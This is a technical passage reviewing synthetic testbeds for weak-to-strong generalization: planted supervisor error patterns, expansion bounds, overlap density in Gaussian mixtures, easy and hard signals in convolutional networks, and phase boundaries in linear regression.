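Fixed seeds make these runs repeatable. Each module has one master seed, and each experiment gets its own stream of random numbers, computed from that seed and the experiment's name, so adding or changing one experiment doesn't change the random numbers in the others. Within a comparison, almost all methods run on the same simulated samples, so differences between those methods can't come from luckier data. Each point is repeated up to 50,000 times to show how much the results vary, which Charikar and colleagues' single seed could not show.

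The code also stops with an error if an exact identity fails by more than one part in a billion, or if a simulated average differs too much from its predicted value. These checks would catch many programming mistakes, but they don't test whether a linear student is a good model of a fine-tuned language model.

### Error patterns a designer can plant

Independent flips are the most favourable error pattern. They satisfy the expansion assumption, because most neighbours of a wrongly labelled example are labelled correctly. Drory and colleagues found that an image classifier's output resembles the mix of labels on nearby training examples, so it usually predicts the most common label among them. In a two-way task with enough neighbours, that label is correct as long as the flip rate is below one half. When Drory and colleagues randomly changed 20 percent of the labels on a set of handwritten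 digits, a network still reached nearly 100 percent accuracy.

Random label flips shrink the values a student learns under squared error. If the labels are +1 and −1 and a share p of them is flipped, the average label at each input is the true one multiplied by 1 − 2p. A student that can express the concept learns these averages when it has unlimited data. With p = 0.2, the supervisor's squared error is 0.8 and the student's is 0.16, although the student gets every sign right. A designer should therefore decide in advance whether to score values or classes. Burns and colleagues caution that error patterns as easy as random noise are very unlike the human errors that matter for supervising advanced AI, so independent flips are better as a control than as a model of a supervisor.

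Errors concentrated in a single region, such as the poodles, violate the expansion assumption because only the examples at the region's edge have correctly labelled neighbours. The student therefore learns the wrong label inside the region. If 20 percent of examples lie in such regions, the student's accuracy should be about 80 percent and its gain over the supervisor about zero. Drory and colleagues found roughly that accuracy when they concentrated the wrong labels, again 20 percent of the total, in groups of similar digits.

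Whether errors form a region depends on the student's features. For a student that can't tell poodles from other dogs, the mislabelled poodles would be scattered among correctly labelled dogs, and the correct labels could outweigh the wrong ones. The designer therefore has to define the region in the student's feature space, or at least check that the errors cluster there.

Errors can also follow a simple rule without lying close together. If the student can express the pseudolabels exactly, it reproduces all of the supervisor's errors. This pattern is compatible with realizability and convexity, so Charikar and colleagues' theorem still holds, but the misfit is zero and so is the gain. Expansion may also hold. If a supervisor mislabels long prompts, for example, many of them will have shorter paraphrases with correct labels. Robustness fails, because a student that has learned to use length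 treats a prompt and its paraphrase differently.

The copyable errors in SciQ and the errors on the longest prompts both fit this prediction. In *Truth as a Compression Artifact in Language Model Training*, Krestnikov (2026) found a similar contrast in four small language models trained from scratch on problems that each appeared with one right and one wrong solution. The largest model favoured the right solutions when the errors were random, but none of the models did when the errors followed a consistent rule, except for one rule of a different design.

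With several supervisors, the designer can also choose how many errors they share. Methods that judge supervisors by how often they agree usually assume independent errors, and shared errors break that assumption. If m supervisors are equally accurate and every pair's errors have correlation ρ, they are equivalent to only m / (1 + (m − 1)ρ) independent supervisors. That number never exceeds 1/ρ, however large m is.

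Panels of language models that judge other models' answers suggest realistic values for ρ. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) reports an average correlation of 0.206 among ten judges, which makes them equivalent to 3.51 independent judges. Changing the model family, prompt style or training seed didn't eliminate the shared errors. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, found a correlation of 0.391 among nine judges, equivalent to 2.18 independent ones. All nine were wrong on 5.1 percent of items, whereas independent errors would have produced less than one such item in the whole set. Even with unlimited judges, panels with these correlations would be equivalent to only about 4.9 and 2.6 independent judges. These models judge answers rather than supply labels to train a student, but correlations between 0.2 and 0.4 would be a plausible range to plant.

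Comparing supervisors can't expose an error they all make, because the error cancels out of every disagreement. Whether a shared error harms the student also depends on the student's features. In an example from Li and Cai, two supervisors share an error that the student can represent and have opposite errors that it can't. Averaging their labels halves the supervisors' squared error, from 2 to 1, but doesn't help the student, which would have filtered out the opposite errors anyway. In another example, adding a less accurate supervisor can't improve the averaged labels, but training the student on the new supervisor alone reduces its inherited error from 1 to 0, because the student can't represent any of the new supervisor's errors.

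## Planting easy and hard features to measure expansion

When a supervisor mislabels a cluster of examples, a student is more likely to correct them if they have many correctly labelled neighbours. Expansion measures how strongly the mislabelled examples are connected to correctly labelled ones. Lang and colleagues used expansion to bound the student's error, but they could only estimate it on natural text. An experimenter who plants the features that connect the examples can set the strength of those connections.

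### Neighbourhoods, robustness and expansion

The definition starts with a neighbourhood function N, which gives each input a set of neighbours. These could be all inputs within some distance or, for text, all fluent paraphrases. The only requirement is symmetry, meaning that if one input is a neighbour of another, the second is also a neighbour of the first.

A student is η-robust at an input if at most a fraction η of the input's neighbours get a different label from the input. With η = 0, every neighbour must get the same label as the input. Lang and colleagues also prove a version of their results for students that only need to give most inputs the same label as most of their neighbours. This version requires expansion to hold even after a small fraction of the connections between neighbours is removed.

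Now take two sets of inputs, A and B. For a group U within B, N(U) is the set of all neighbours of its members. The sets satisfy (c, q)-expansion if

P(N(U) | A) > c × P(U | B) for every group U with P(U | B) > q.

To study corrections, let B be the correctly labelled examples of one class and A the wrongly labelled examples of the same class. If c is 0.5, a group containing 80 percent of B must have more than 40 percent of A as neighbours. The threshold q exempts small groups. The condition also has to hold only for groups that some available student would get right robustly.

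Let α be the supervisor's error rate in the class, D the share of examples on which student and supervisor disagree, and R the share on which the student isn't robust. The bound for correcting wrong labels is

student's error ≤ D + α(1 − 1.5c) + 2αR / (1 − 2α).

It applies if α is below one half, q is below 0.75(1 − 2α), and the student disagrees with the supervisor or isn't robust on at most (1 − α + 3cα)/4 of the class.

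In a two-way task, the student's error is exactly D + α − 2K, where K is the share of examples on which the student corrects the supervisor. We subtract 2K because D + α counts each corrected example twice, once as a disagreement and once as a supervisor error, although the student gets it right. Expansion guarantees a minimum value of K because the examples that the student gets right have wrongly labelled neighbours, and a robust student gives those neighbours the same, correct label. For a student that is robust everywhere, the conditions ensure that K is at least 0.75cα, which gives the bound.

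Lang and colleagues also prove a tighter version, which they use in their experiments:

student's error ≤ (D − α(2c′ − 1) + 2c′αR) / (1 − 2c′α), where c′ = c / (1 − α + cα).

### A ten-point example

Suppose a class contains ten equally likely points, the supervisor mislabels two of them, and all ten are neighbours of one another. Any group of correctly labelled points, even a single point, has both mislabelled points as neighbours. The expansion condition therefore holds for any c below 1.

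A fully robust student must give all ten points the same label. If that label were wrong, the student would disagree with the supervisor on 80 percent of the points, more than the 33.5 percent that the theorem allows, so the student gets all ten right. It disagrees with the supervisor on two points, so D is 0.2 and the bound is 0.2 + 0.2 × (1 − 1.35) = 0.13. That is below the supervisor's error of 0.20, so the theorem guarantees a gain. The student's true error is 0, and the tighter version of the bound gives about 0.05.

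Without any connections between right and wrong points, c is 0 and the bound rises to 0.40. The theorem requires a positive c, but the formula still holds at zero because the student's error can't exceed its disagreement with the supervisor plus the supervisor's own error. If the points have no neighbours at all, every student is robust, including one that keeps both of the supervisor's mistakes and mislabels two more points. That student also has a D of 0.2, and its error equals the bound of 0.40.

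In an intermediate case, only one of the two mislabelled points is a neighbour of the correctly labelled ones. The table treats c as exactly 0.5 here, although it must be slightly lower.

| Mislabelled points connected to right ones | c | Mistakes corrected | D | Bound | True error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both | 0.9 | both | 0.2 | 0.13 | 0 |
| One | 0.5 | the connected one | 0.1 | 0.15 | 0.1 |
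| One | 0.5 | both | 0.2 | 0.25 | 0 |
| Neither | 0 | both | 0.2 | 0.40 | 0 |
| Neither | 0 | neither | 0 | 0.20 | 0.2 |

When only one mislabelled point has connections, correcting the other one as well makes the student better but the bound worse. This is because the theorem counts only the corrections that expansion forces, and the extra disagreement enters the bound as a possible new mistake. A high bound therefore doesn't mean the student will fail. To test the mechanism as well as the guarantee, an experimenter should vary c and count the corrections directly, which is easy when the concept is planted.

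### Extending to unlabelled points

Some supervisors label only part of the data, such as a keyword rule that gives no label to a text without the keywords. Lang and colleagues call the student's success on such unlabelled inputs coverage expansion, and the same neighbourhood idea explains it. If a robust student gets an unlabelled point wrong, it also gets that point's correctly labelled neighbours wrong, so it disagrees with the supervisor on them. Low disagreement on the labelled points therefore limits the error on the unlabelled ones.

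For a fully robust student, this argument limits the error on unlabelled points to D / (c(1 − α)), or to q if that is larger. Lang and colleagues get a much tighter limit by also assuming that groups of unlabelled points have enough wrongly labelled neighbours. A student that gets those unlabelled points right must disagree with the supervisor on the wrongly labelled neighbours, so less of the observed disagreement can come from mistakes. The limit becomes (D − cα) / (c(1 − 2α)), again with q as a minimum.

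Suppose the ten-point example also has ten unlabelled points, all neighbours of each other and of the original ten. With c = 0.9 and D = 0.2, the simple limit is 0.28 and the better limit is 0.04. The true error is again 0, because a robust student gives all twenty points the same label.

### Estimating expansion on film reviews

The number of groups to check grows from 255 with eight correctly labelled points to about 10^301 with 1,000. A dataset of natural text also rarely contains two reviews that paraphrase each other, so a sample may contain no neighbours at all, even if the population of all possible reviews has strong expansion.

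Lang and colleagues therefore generated neighbours for the film reviews that their rule had labelled by counting "incredible" and "horrible". For example, the rule wrongly gives a positive label to a negative review that calls a film an incredible burden. To make a neighbour, a paraphrase model first rewrote the review without either word. GPT-4 then paraphrased a random sentence from the result to include "horrible", the word that matches the review's true sentiment, so that the rule would label the new review correctly. The researchers used a classifier trained on true labels to check that the sentiment hadn't changed, although that classifier is wrong on 10.6 percent of reviews.

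The student was a linear classifier on features from SentenceBERT, a pretrained text model. To look for groups that expanded badly, they trained it five times on random 80 percent subsets of the pseudolabelled reviews. Each student defined one group, the correctly pseudolabelled reviews that it also classified correctly, and they took the lowest expansion among the five groups.

| | Negative reviews | Positive reviews |
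|---|---|---|
| **Reviews the rule labelled** | | |
| Supervisor's error | 0.11 | 0.33 |
| Estimated expansion | 0.848 | 0.497 |
| Student's disagreement with supervisor | 0.12 | 0.29 |
| Bound on student's error | 0.05 | 0.37 |
| Student's actual error | 0.04 | 0.35 |
| **Reviews the rule left unlabelled** | | |
| Estimated expansion, correctly labelled neighbours | 0.16 | 0.75 |
| Estimated expansion, wrongly labelled neighbours | 0.98 | 0.55 |
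| Bound on student's error | 0.37 | 0.33 |
| Student's actual error | 0.16 | 0.29 |

The table shows the student's worst errors across the five runs. On average, the student was slightly more accurate than the rule on positive reviews too, at 69.1 percent against 67.1 percent. The appendix gives an average error of 4.5 percent on negative reviews, so the reported worst case of 4 percent must be a little too low.

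On the labelled reviews, the bounds are close to the actual errors and correctly separate the class with a clear gain from the one without. But this is less impressive than it looks, because the estimate of expansion comes from the trained students. Leaving robustness aside, each student's expansion is its accuracy on the rewritten versions of mislabelled reviews, divided by its accuracy on correctly labelled reviews. A student that does well on the rewritten versions will probably do well on the originals. The estimate therefore describes the trained student's behaviour and isn't an independent measurement of the data.

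A search over only five groups can also miss the one that expands worst and so overestimate c. Suppose seven of the eight correctly labelled points in the earlier example have both mislabelled points as neighbours, while the eighth has neither. The eighth point alone has an expansion of zero, but a search that tries only larger groups would never notice. (A q above one eighth would exempt this group.)

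Sampling error adds to the problem. Lang and colleagues prove that the estimate can't exceed the true value by much if the sample is large compared with the complexity of the student's class. But the rule covers only 6 percent of reviews and mislabels only around 100 negative ones in a test set of 25,000. The student has 768 features, so the guarantee is almost useless at this sample size.

Trying only one generated neighbour for each review can make the estimate too low instead, and nobody knows which error is larger here.

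The bounds also leave out the term for non-robust examples. For negative reviews, including it would push the bound above the supervisor's error if the student were non-robust on more than about a quarter of examples. That could easily happen under the strict definition, in which one paraphrase with a different label is enough to make a review non-robust.

The evidence on unlabelled reviews is weaker. The student did much better than guessing, but the bounds put the two classes in the wrong order. The bound for negative reviews is also very sensitive to small errors in the expansion estimate. If the true expansion towards correctly labelled neighbours were 0.14 instead of 0.16, the bound would rise from 0.37 to about 0.7.

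A comparison with a simpler student gives better evidence that the representation matters. Lang and colleagues trained a linear classifier on word counts using the same pseudolabels. It copied the rule exactly on the labelled reviews and called every unlabelled review negative, and its overall accuracy was 50.1 percent. The SentenceBERT student reached 81.8 percent, against a strong ceiling of 89.4 percent. A classifier that relies on two words changes its answer when a paraphrase removes them, so it isn't robust and expansion doesn't help it.

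The direction of expansion also matters. An earlier theorem by Wei, Shen and colleagues (2020) requires groups of wrongly labelled examples to have enough correctly labelled neighbours, with a minimum expansion of α / (1 − α). Lang and colleagues estimated this reverse expansion at 0.17 for negative reviews, above the minimum of 0.12, but at 0.32 for positive reviews, below the minimum of 0.49. A testbed built to check one theorem may therefore not meet the other's expansion requirement.

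### Planting perfect expansion

Lang and colleagues show that their theorems include a 1998 result by Blum and Mitchell as a special case. Blum and Mitchell studied inputs with two parts, or views, that are independent once the class is known. Suppose the supervisor uses only the first view and the student only the second. Call two inputs neighbours if they have the same second view. The student must then give neighbours the same label, so it is perfectly robust, and c = 1 with q = 0.

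In a simple testbed, the experimenter draws the class, then draws the two views separately. For a two-way task, the student's error in each class is exactly (D − α) / (1 − 2α), where D is the student's rate of disagreement with the supervisor in that class and α is the supervisor's error there. If the supervisor's error is 20 percent, a student that disagrees with it on 20 percent of examples makes no mistakes, and one that disagrees on 26 percent has an error of 10 percent. The student can't get its disagreement below 20 percent, so the best fit to the pseudolabels is also the true concept.

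The recipe is also a good baseline for breaking the assumption gradually. If the experimenter makes some inputs hard in both views, the supervisor's mistakes will concentrate where the student's view is unusual. Those mistakes will then have fewer correctly labelled neighbours, and c will fall.

### Overlap density in a Gaussian mixture

Shin and colleagues plant a different kind of connection, using inputs with 20 easy dimensions and 20 hard ones. An easy-only input has information about its class in the easy dimensions, a hard-only input in the hard dimensions, and an overlap input in both. Within each informative set of dimensions, the mean of the inputs is a fixed vector for one class and its negative for the other. Every dimension has Gaussian noise with a variance of 5.

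Both models are logistic regressions, but the supervisor receives zeros in place of the hard dimensions. It can label easy-only and overlap inputs fairly well but has to guess on hard-only ones. The student receives all the dimensions, so it can apply what it learns from overlap inputs to hard-only ones.

Shin and colleagues kept 100 easy-only and 100 hard-only inputs and added overlap inputs five at a time. They found three regimes:

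- With very few overlap inputs, the student struggled to learn the hard feature and could be worse than the supervisor even on easy inputs.
- As the overlap grew, the student's accuracy rose quickly and passed the supervisor's.
- With a large overlap, the student approached the strong ceiling.

Most of the gain came from hard-only inputs. On easy-only inputs, the student started below the supervisor and caught up but didn't surpass it. On overlap inputs, the student also started below the supervisor but eventually surpassed it, because it could combine both features.

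When Shin and colleagues instead trained the student on more easy-only inputs, it didn't improve on hard-only ones. Training on more hard-only inputs didn't help either, because the supervisor's labels for them are close to random. So in this design, the student needs overlap inputs to learn the hard feature.

However, the main simulation doesn't isolate the effect of density. According to the appendix, the student trained only on the overlap inputs, so a higher density also meant a larger training set. The student had 40 weights to learn but only a handful of examples in the first steps. Shin and colleagues attribute its poor early performance to wrong labels, but too little data would have a similar effect.

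Training only on overlap inputs also changes which effect the simulation tests. The student never sees the supervisor's bad labels for hard-only inputs, so its success on those inputs shows extension to unlabelled points, not correction of bad labels.

Another simulation comes closer to separating density from sample size. Shin and colleagues replaced some overlap inputs with other inputs while keeping the training set the same size. Adding hard-only inputs, which have nearly random labels, was the most harmful. Adding easy-only inputs made little difference until they were about 30 percent of the training set, after which the student relied too heavily on the easy feature. So even with a fixed amount of data, the results depend on both the share of overlap inputs and the kind of inputs that make up the rest.

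Shin and colleagues connect overlap to expansion with a theorem about hard-only inputs. Suppose the supervisor guesses on these inputs, so its error there is 0.5, and the expansion parameter c is 0.9 between the correctly labelled overlap inputs and the wrongly labelled hard-only ones. For a robust student that agrees with the supervisor on the overlap inputs and gets every hard-only input right, the error bound is 0.5 + 0.5 − 2 × 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.1. The share of overlap inputs doesn't appear in the bound because expansion compares proportions within each group, so c could stay the same even if overlap inputs became ten times rarer. Overlap density matters mainly because a student needs enough overlap inputs to learn the hard feature from a finite sample, which the theorem doesn't cover.

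### Finding the overlap without being told

Shin and colleagues' detector first labels the inputs on which the supervisor is least confident as hard-only. It then scores each remaining input against the hard-only ones by multiplying their features together and adding up the results. Inputs with high scores count as overlap, because they should share the hard feature. An algorithm that detects abrupt changes in the sorted scores sets the thresholds for both steps.

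A planted mixture is ideal for measuring how often low supervisor confidence identifies hard-only inputs, but Shin and colleagues don't report a recovery rate. They prove that these inputs are easy to find if the supervisor receives only zeros for them, since its confidence is then at its minimum. In the simulated mixture, the easy dimensions of hard-only inputs contain noise, so the supervisor will sometimes be confident about them by chance.

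They also prove a limit on how often an easy-only input gets a higher score than an overlap input when the detector compares both with one hard-only input. The limit gets worse with more noise and more dimensions. They don't give the range they drew the average values from, but if it was 0 to 1, the limit in their simulation is about 0.99, which is almost no guarantee. A direct calculation under the same assumption suggests the order would be wrong about 44 percent of the time, only slightly better than chance. The full detector uses the highest score across many hard-only inputs, so its accuracy could differ.

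Indirect evidence comes from a simulation in which an algorithm chose where to collect data. Four sources had overlap densities between 0.05 and 0.2, and a fifth had 0.8. The algorithm collected 100 inputs per round for 50 rounds, favouring sources where the detector had found more overlap while still sampling the others. It increasingly chose the fifth source, and its students beat those trained on randomly chosen sources. A detector can pass this test while misclassifying many individual inputs, since the test only requires it to separate sources with very different densities. The same caution applies to Shin and colleagues' tests on language models, which rely on the detector throughout.

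### Easy and hard signals for a neural network

In Shin and colleagues' mixture, the supervisor fails because the experimenter hides part of the input. *From Linear to Nonlinear* (Oh, Song and Yun, 2025) gives both models the full input but makes one signal too complicated for the supervisor. Each input has three patches, like small regions of a photograph, in random order. Two contain signals about the class, and the third contains only noise.

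An easy signal is a fixed vector for each class. A hard signal is also a fixed vector for each class, but it can appear with a positive or negative sign. The supervisor is a linear convolutional network, which applies the same weights to every patch and adds up the results. Weights that classify the positive version of a hard signal correctly will misclassify the negative version, so the supervisor is wrong on exactly half of the inputs that contain only a hard signal, however it is trained. The student has an extra nonlinear step, so it can use separate filters for the two versions, and some setting of its weights classifies every input correctly.

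The student could also copy the supervisor perfectly. If two of its filters have opposite weights and contribute with opposite signs, together they reproduce the linear model, including its mistakes. The student can therefore represent both the true concept and the pseudolabels, and which one it learns depends on training.

In the experiment, 40 percent of inputs had only the easy signal, 30 percent had only the hard signal and 30 percent had both. With this mixture, a linear supervisor's expected accuracy is at most 85 percent. The supervisor, trained on 5,000 true labels, reached 85.1 percent. Oh and colleagues then trained students on three different numbers of pseudolabelled examples.

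With 75 examples, the student fitted every pseudolabel but was only about as accurate as the supervisor on new inputs. Oh and colleagues call this harmful overfitting. The noise patches had 2,000 dimensions and were more than ten times as long as the signals, so the student could memorise each example by its noise without learning the hard signal.

With 2,000 examples, the student still fitted the training labels faster than it improved on new inputs, but it ended up more accurate than the supervisor. The hard signals now appeared with correct labels often enough for the student to learn them. Memorising the remaining wrong labels was an example of benign overfitting. It did little harm because the noise in one input doesn't recur in another.

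With 20,000 examples, the order reversed. Accuracy on new inputs rose first and became nearly perfect, while agreement with the pseudolabels stayed close to 85 percent. We would expect this from a student that has learned the true concept, because such a student disagrees with the supervisor exactly where the supervisor is wrong. With further training, agreement rose and accuracy on new inputs fell.

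Oh and colleagues prove that a good stopping point exists in the last case, but they explain the later decline only intuitively. Once the student is confidently right about the correctly labelled examples, those examples have little influence on further training. The wrongly labelled hard-only examples then dominate, and the student begins to unlearn the hard signals.

The share of inputs with both signals was 30 percent in all three runs, but the gain ranged from almost nothing to nearly everything available, depending on the amount of data and the length of training. Overlap density alone therefore can't determine the gain. This design also tests the correction of wrong labels more directly than Shin and colleagues' main simulation, because the student trains on the mislabelled hard-only inputs too.

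In the theorem for small datasets, the change from harmful to benign overfitting depends on n × p² × s⁴ / (σ⁴ × d), where n is the number of pseudolabelled examples, p the share with both signals, s the length of the hard signal, σ the noise level and d the dimension. This quantity is about 0.5 with 75 examples and 13.5 with 2,000. The theorem doesn't specify the constant value at which the change happens, so the experiment is consistent with the formula but doesn't test it closely. Changing the signal strength and sample size together while keeping the quantity fixed would be a much stronger test.

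The experiment is also well outside the theorems' conditions. They require the dimension to be larger than the square of the number of the supervisor's training labels, which is 25 million here, but the experiment's dimension is 2,000. They also require far more inputs with both signals than hard-only inputs, and the experiment has equal numbers. The three outcomes evidently don't depend on these conditions, but because the experiment doesn't meet them, it can't confirm the theorems' exact predictions.

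The theorem on harmful overfitting guarantees only that the student's error is at least 0.12 times the share of hard-only inputs, or 3.6 percent in this experiment. The supervisor's error is about 15 percent, so a student could suffer from harmful overfitting in this sense and still have a large gain. The theorem therefore doesn't imply the lack of a gain with 75 examples, which is an experimental result.

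### A version with handwritten digits

Oh and colleagues also built a semi-synthetic version from MNIST, a set of handwritten digit images. They dimmed the digits 4 to 9 to 2 percent of their original brightness, replaced the borders of all images with noise, and joined images into pairs whose digits were both even or both odd. The task was to classify each pair as even or odd. Bright digits were the easy signals and dim digits were the hard signals. The supervisor was a small fully connected network trained on 500 true labels, and the student was a convolutional network.

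| Pseudolabelled examples | Supervisor's accuracy (%) | Student's accuracy (%) | Gain (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 86.06 | 84.62 | −1.44 |
| 1,000 | 85.93 | 88.34 | 2.41 |
| 1,500 | 86.42 | 88.46 | 2.04 |
| 2,000 | 86.69 | 87.44 | 0.75 |
| 2,500 | 85.86 | 86.55 | 0.69 |

The gain rises and then falls, as in the synthetic experiment when students train for too long. But these are averages of only five runs, and the student's accuracy had a standard deviation of 1.2 to 4 points, so the later decline could be due to chance. Oh and colleagues also trained every student for the same 300 epochs, so the results don't show whether stopping earlier would have preserved the gain.

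The planted difficulty was imperfect too. If the digits are equally common and paired at random, 36 percent of images contain two dim digits. A supervisor that couldn't detect dim digits at all would then be right at most about 82 percent of the time. The actual supervisors reached about 86 percent, so they probably learned something from the dim digits. Checking the supervisors' accuracy on each type of pair would show how well the planting worked.

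### Computing expansion in a planted design

Neither Shin and colleagues nor Oh and colleagues computed c, although both groups knew which features every synthetic input contained. In Oh and colleagues' design, one could call two inputs neighbours if they share a signal patch. The mislabelled hard-only inputs would then have correctly labelled neighbours among the inputs with both signals.

Easy-only inputs would have almost no mislabelled neighbours, and they make up about 47 percent of the correctly labelled inputs. The basic theorem for a whole class could therefore apply only if q were large enough to exempt them. With a supervisor error of 15 percent, q must also be below 0.525, which leaves a narrow range. Shin and colleagues' theorem avoids this problem by considering only the connections between overlap and hard-only inputs. An experimenter could compute c for those connections, then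 remove some of them by making certain hard signals appear only in hard-only inputs. If expansion explains the gain, the student should stop correcting the supervisor's mistakes on inputs with those signals and continue to correct the rest.

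## Regression models that predict when the student wins

In linear regression, theorists can often calculate the average errors of the supervisor and the student before running a simulation. The calculation gives a phase boundary, the parameter value at which the student's gain over the supervisor changes sign. A simulation can then test whether the student starts to win near that value. This is a stricter test than checking an upper limit on the student's error, because a loose limit can hold even when the actual error is far below it.

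Zeinalpour and Najafi work out the most detailed case. An input is a list of p Gaussian numbers, and the concept is a weighted sum of them with randomly drawn weights. The supervisor learns from n noisy true labels, where n is smaller than p. Infinitely many sets of weights fit these labels perfectly, and the supervisor uses the set with the smallest sum of squares, a rule called minimum-norm interpolation. The supervisor then labels m fresh inputs, and the student applies the same rule to those pseudolabels. Both models have p weights to learn, so any gain must come from the number of pseudolabels.

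### Why the student copies once m reaches p

Each pseudolabel gives the student one equation in p unknown weights, and the supervisor's weights satisfy all the equations. If the inputs are random and the number of pseudolabels m is at least p, there is no other solution, so the student is identical to the supervisor and the gain is zero.

If the student has fewer training inputs (m) than weights (p), many solutions fit the pseudolabels. The smallest one keeps the part of the supervisor's weights that lies in the space spanned by the inputs and drops the rest. Suppose the supervisor's weights are 3 and 4, and the student sees a single input, (1, 0). The pseudolabel is 3, so the student learns the weights 3 and 0. These are better than the supervisor's weights if the true weights are 3 and 0, but worse if the true weights are 3 and 4.

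The student therefore learns nothing the supervisor didn't already have, and it can beat the supervisor only if what it drops is mostly error. Charikar and colleagues' testbed has 2,000 pseudolabels and 16 features, so this mechanism can't explain any of the gain there, which came from the difference between the two models' features.

### Why equal variances allow no gain

If the inputs vary equally in every direction, the space they span has no preferred orientation. On average it keeps a share m/p of the squared length of any vector. Let w be the true weights, b the supervisor's weights and Pb the part of b that the student keeps. The student's error is

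|Pb − w|² = |Pb|² − 2w·Pb + |w|².

Averaging over the student's inputs multiplies the first two terms by m/p, compared with their values when the student keeps everything. The result is

student's error = (m/p) × |b − w|² + (1 − m/p) × |w|².

The first squared length is the supervisor's error, and |w|² is the error of a model that always predicts zero. The student's error is a weighted average of the two. If the supervisor's error is 60 percent of the zero model's and m is half of p, the student's error is 80 percent of the zero model's.

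Zeinalpour and Najafi conclude that no gain is possible in this case without an explicit penalty on large weights. Setting the variances equal in their general expression for the gain shows one exception, when the supervisor is worse than always predicting zero. This happens when the variance of the label noise exceeds p − n. The noiseless labels have a variance of about p, so if n is half of p, the noise must have more than half the variance of the signal. The student then wins only because its predictions are closer to zero than the supervisor's.

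### How a power-law spectrum creates a winning range

Zeinalpour and Najafi therefore give the directions unequal variances. Direction i has variance i^(−α), which declines faster when α is larger. The student's inputs vary mostly along the first few directions, so the space they span tends to include those. They prove that the expected share of a direction that the student keeps never falls as that direction's variance rises. The expected shares add up to m, and each is strictly between zero and one, so the student filters the directions without a sharp cut-off.

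The filter helps because the supervisor's weights are least reliable in the low-variance directions. According to the formulas, the noise-to-signal ratio along a direction with variance λ is proportional to 1/(λ + τ), where τ is a positive constant that depends on n and the spectrum. The student keeps less of the supervisor's weights along directions where this ratio is high.

Filtering also has costs. The student loses part of the concept, and relying on only m random inputs adds an error of its own. Without label noise there is nothing useful to remove, and the predicted gain is negative for every m below p. With noise, the outcome for large p depends on α and on whether m grows along with p:

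| Decline of the spectrum | m grows in proportion to p | m stays fixed as p grows, with low noise |
|---|---|---|
| α between 1 and 2 | gain at every ratio m/p below 1 | gain once m passes a critical number |
| α between 2 and about 2.4 | gain once m/p passes a critical ratio, up to 1 | no gain at any m |

When the student has many pseudolabels but their number is still a tiny fraction of p, the supervisor's error is almost entirely noise, and the formula for the gain reduces to (2 − α) times that error. The gain therefore changes sign at α = 2. The 2 comes from expanding the square of the student's new error. If the student could subtract all of the supervisor's noise, the cross term would remove the noise error twice and the squared term would add it back once. Random inputs raise the amount added back from one to α times the noise error, so the student removes 20 percent of the supervisor's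 error at α = 1.8 and adds 20 percent at α = 2.2.

For α below 2, the critical number of pseudolabels grows as the supervisor gets better. When noise is low, it is proportional to the noise variance raised to the power −1/(α − 1). Halving the noise variance at α = 1.8 therefore multiplies the critical number by about 2.4.

The upper end of the winning range is p pseudolabels, where the student becomes a copy of its supervisor. In this model, too many pseudolabels therefore produce a tie, while too few can produce a loss. Zeinalpour and Najafi point to distillation experiments on language models in which the gain also shrank as the number of supervisor-labelled examples grew.

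### Checking the boundary by simulation

Zeinalpour and Najafi simulated the model with p = 400 and n = 200 in 1,000 random trials. The table gives the values of m at which the gain changes sign. These values aren't whole numbers because they mark where a curve crosses zero.

| α | Noise variance | Formula for p = 400 | Simulation | Limit with m fixed | Limit with m/p fixed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
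| 1.8 | 0.5 | 15.25 | 17.39 | 24.47 | always a gain |
| 1.8 | 2 | always a gain | always a gain | always a gain | always a gain |
| 2.2 | 0.5 | 33.64 | 38.36 | always a loss | 33.6 |
| 2.2 | 2 | 3.73 and 28.38 | 2.54 and 29.14 | 3.23 | 33.6 |

The formula predicts the right pattern in all four settings. In the last one, it correctly predicts that the student wins with at most three pseudolabels, then loses until just below 30, where it starts winning again. This match is hard to explain as an accident of fitting, because the formula has no adjustable constants.

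The exact crossing points agree less well. With low noise, both simulated crossings are 14 percent higher than predicted. The gain is close to zero near a crossing, so a small error in the predicted gain can move the crossing by several pseudolabels. The limits for infinite p are even less reliable. At α = 1.8 with low noise, one limit puts the boundary 41 percent too high, and the other gives no boundary. Experimenters should therefore use the formula for the actual p.

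When m/p is fixed and p goes to infinity, noise only scales the gain, so it can't change the gain's sign. The critical ratio for α = 2.2 is therefore about 0.084 at both noise levels, although the informal statement of the theorem lists noise among the quantities that determine this ratio.

Zeinalpour and Najafi checked the effect of size by evaluating the formula at p = 200, 400, 800 and 1,000 and comparing the curves with both limits. With m fixed, the boundary for α = 1.8 and low noise moved up towards the limiting value as p grew. With m/p fixed, the curves quickly converged to their limit, except at very small ratios. These comparisons only test the formula against its own limits. The reported simulations all use p = 400, so they don't show how quickly the gap between formula and simulation shrinks as p grows.

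The simulations matter most when m is small. Standard theorems justify the formula when m grows in proportion to p, but Zeinalpour and Najafi assume that it still holds when m is fixed. The simulated averages followed the formula closely in that case too.

### When the student has more features

In a second testbed, Zeinalpour and Najafi use random-feature networks, which have fixed random weights in the first layer and train only the second. Here each feature is just a random weighted sum of the inputs. The concept depends on k high-variance coordinates, and the remaining coordinates are low-variance background. The labels have no noise and the supervisor trains on unlimited data, so all of its error comes from having too few features.

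If the student has more than p features and more than p pseudolabels, it copies the supervisor exactly. Otherwise, the scarcer of the two, which Zeinalpour and Najafi call the active bottleneck, determines how much of the supervisor's error passes to the student. Having more of the other makes the student's estimates less noisy.

In the main simulation, p is 400, the concept uses 20 coordinates and the supervisor has 16 features. The large-p formulas predict these winning ranges:

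| What varies | What stays fixed | Predicted winning ranges |
|---|---|---|
| Number of pseudolabels | 320 student features | about 45 to 143, and above 649 |
| Number of student features | 200 pseudolabels | about 25 to 95, and above 430 |

A student with 320 features wins with 100 pseudolabels, loses with 400 and wins again with 700. With 200 pseudolabels, a student with 50 features wins and one with 300 loses. Adding pseudolabels or features therefore doesn't reliably help the student win, even though every winning student here has more features than its supervisor.

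Over 200 trials, the simulated gain stayed close to the formula for p = 400, except where the number of pseudolabels was near the number of student features. At that point the student has just enough weights to fit every pseudolabel, and small changes in the data can greatly change its weights.

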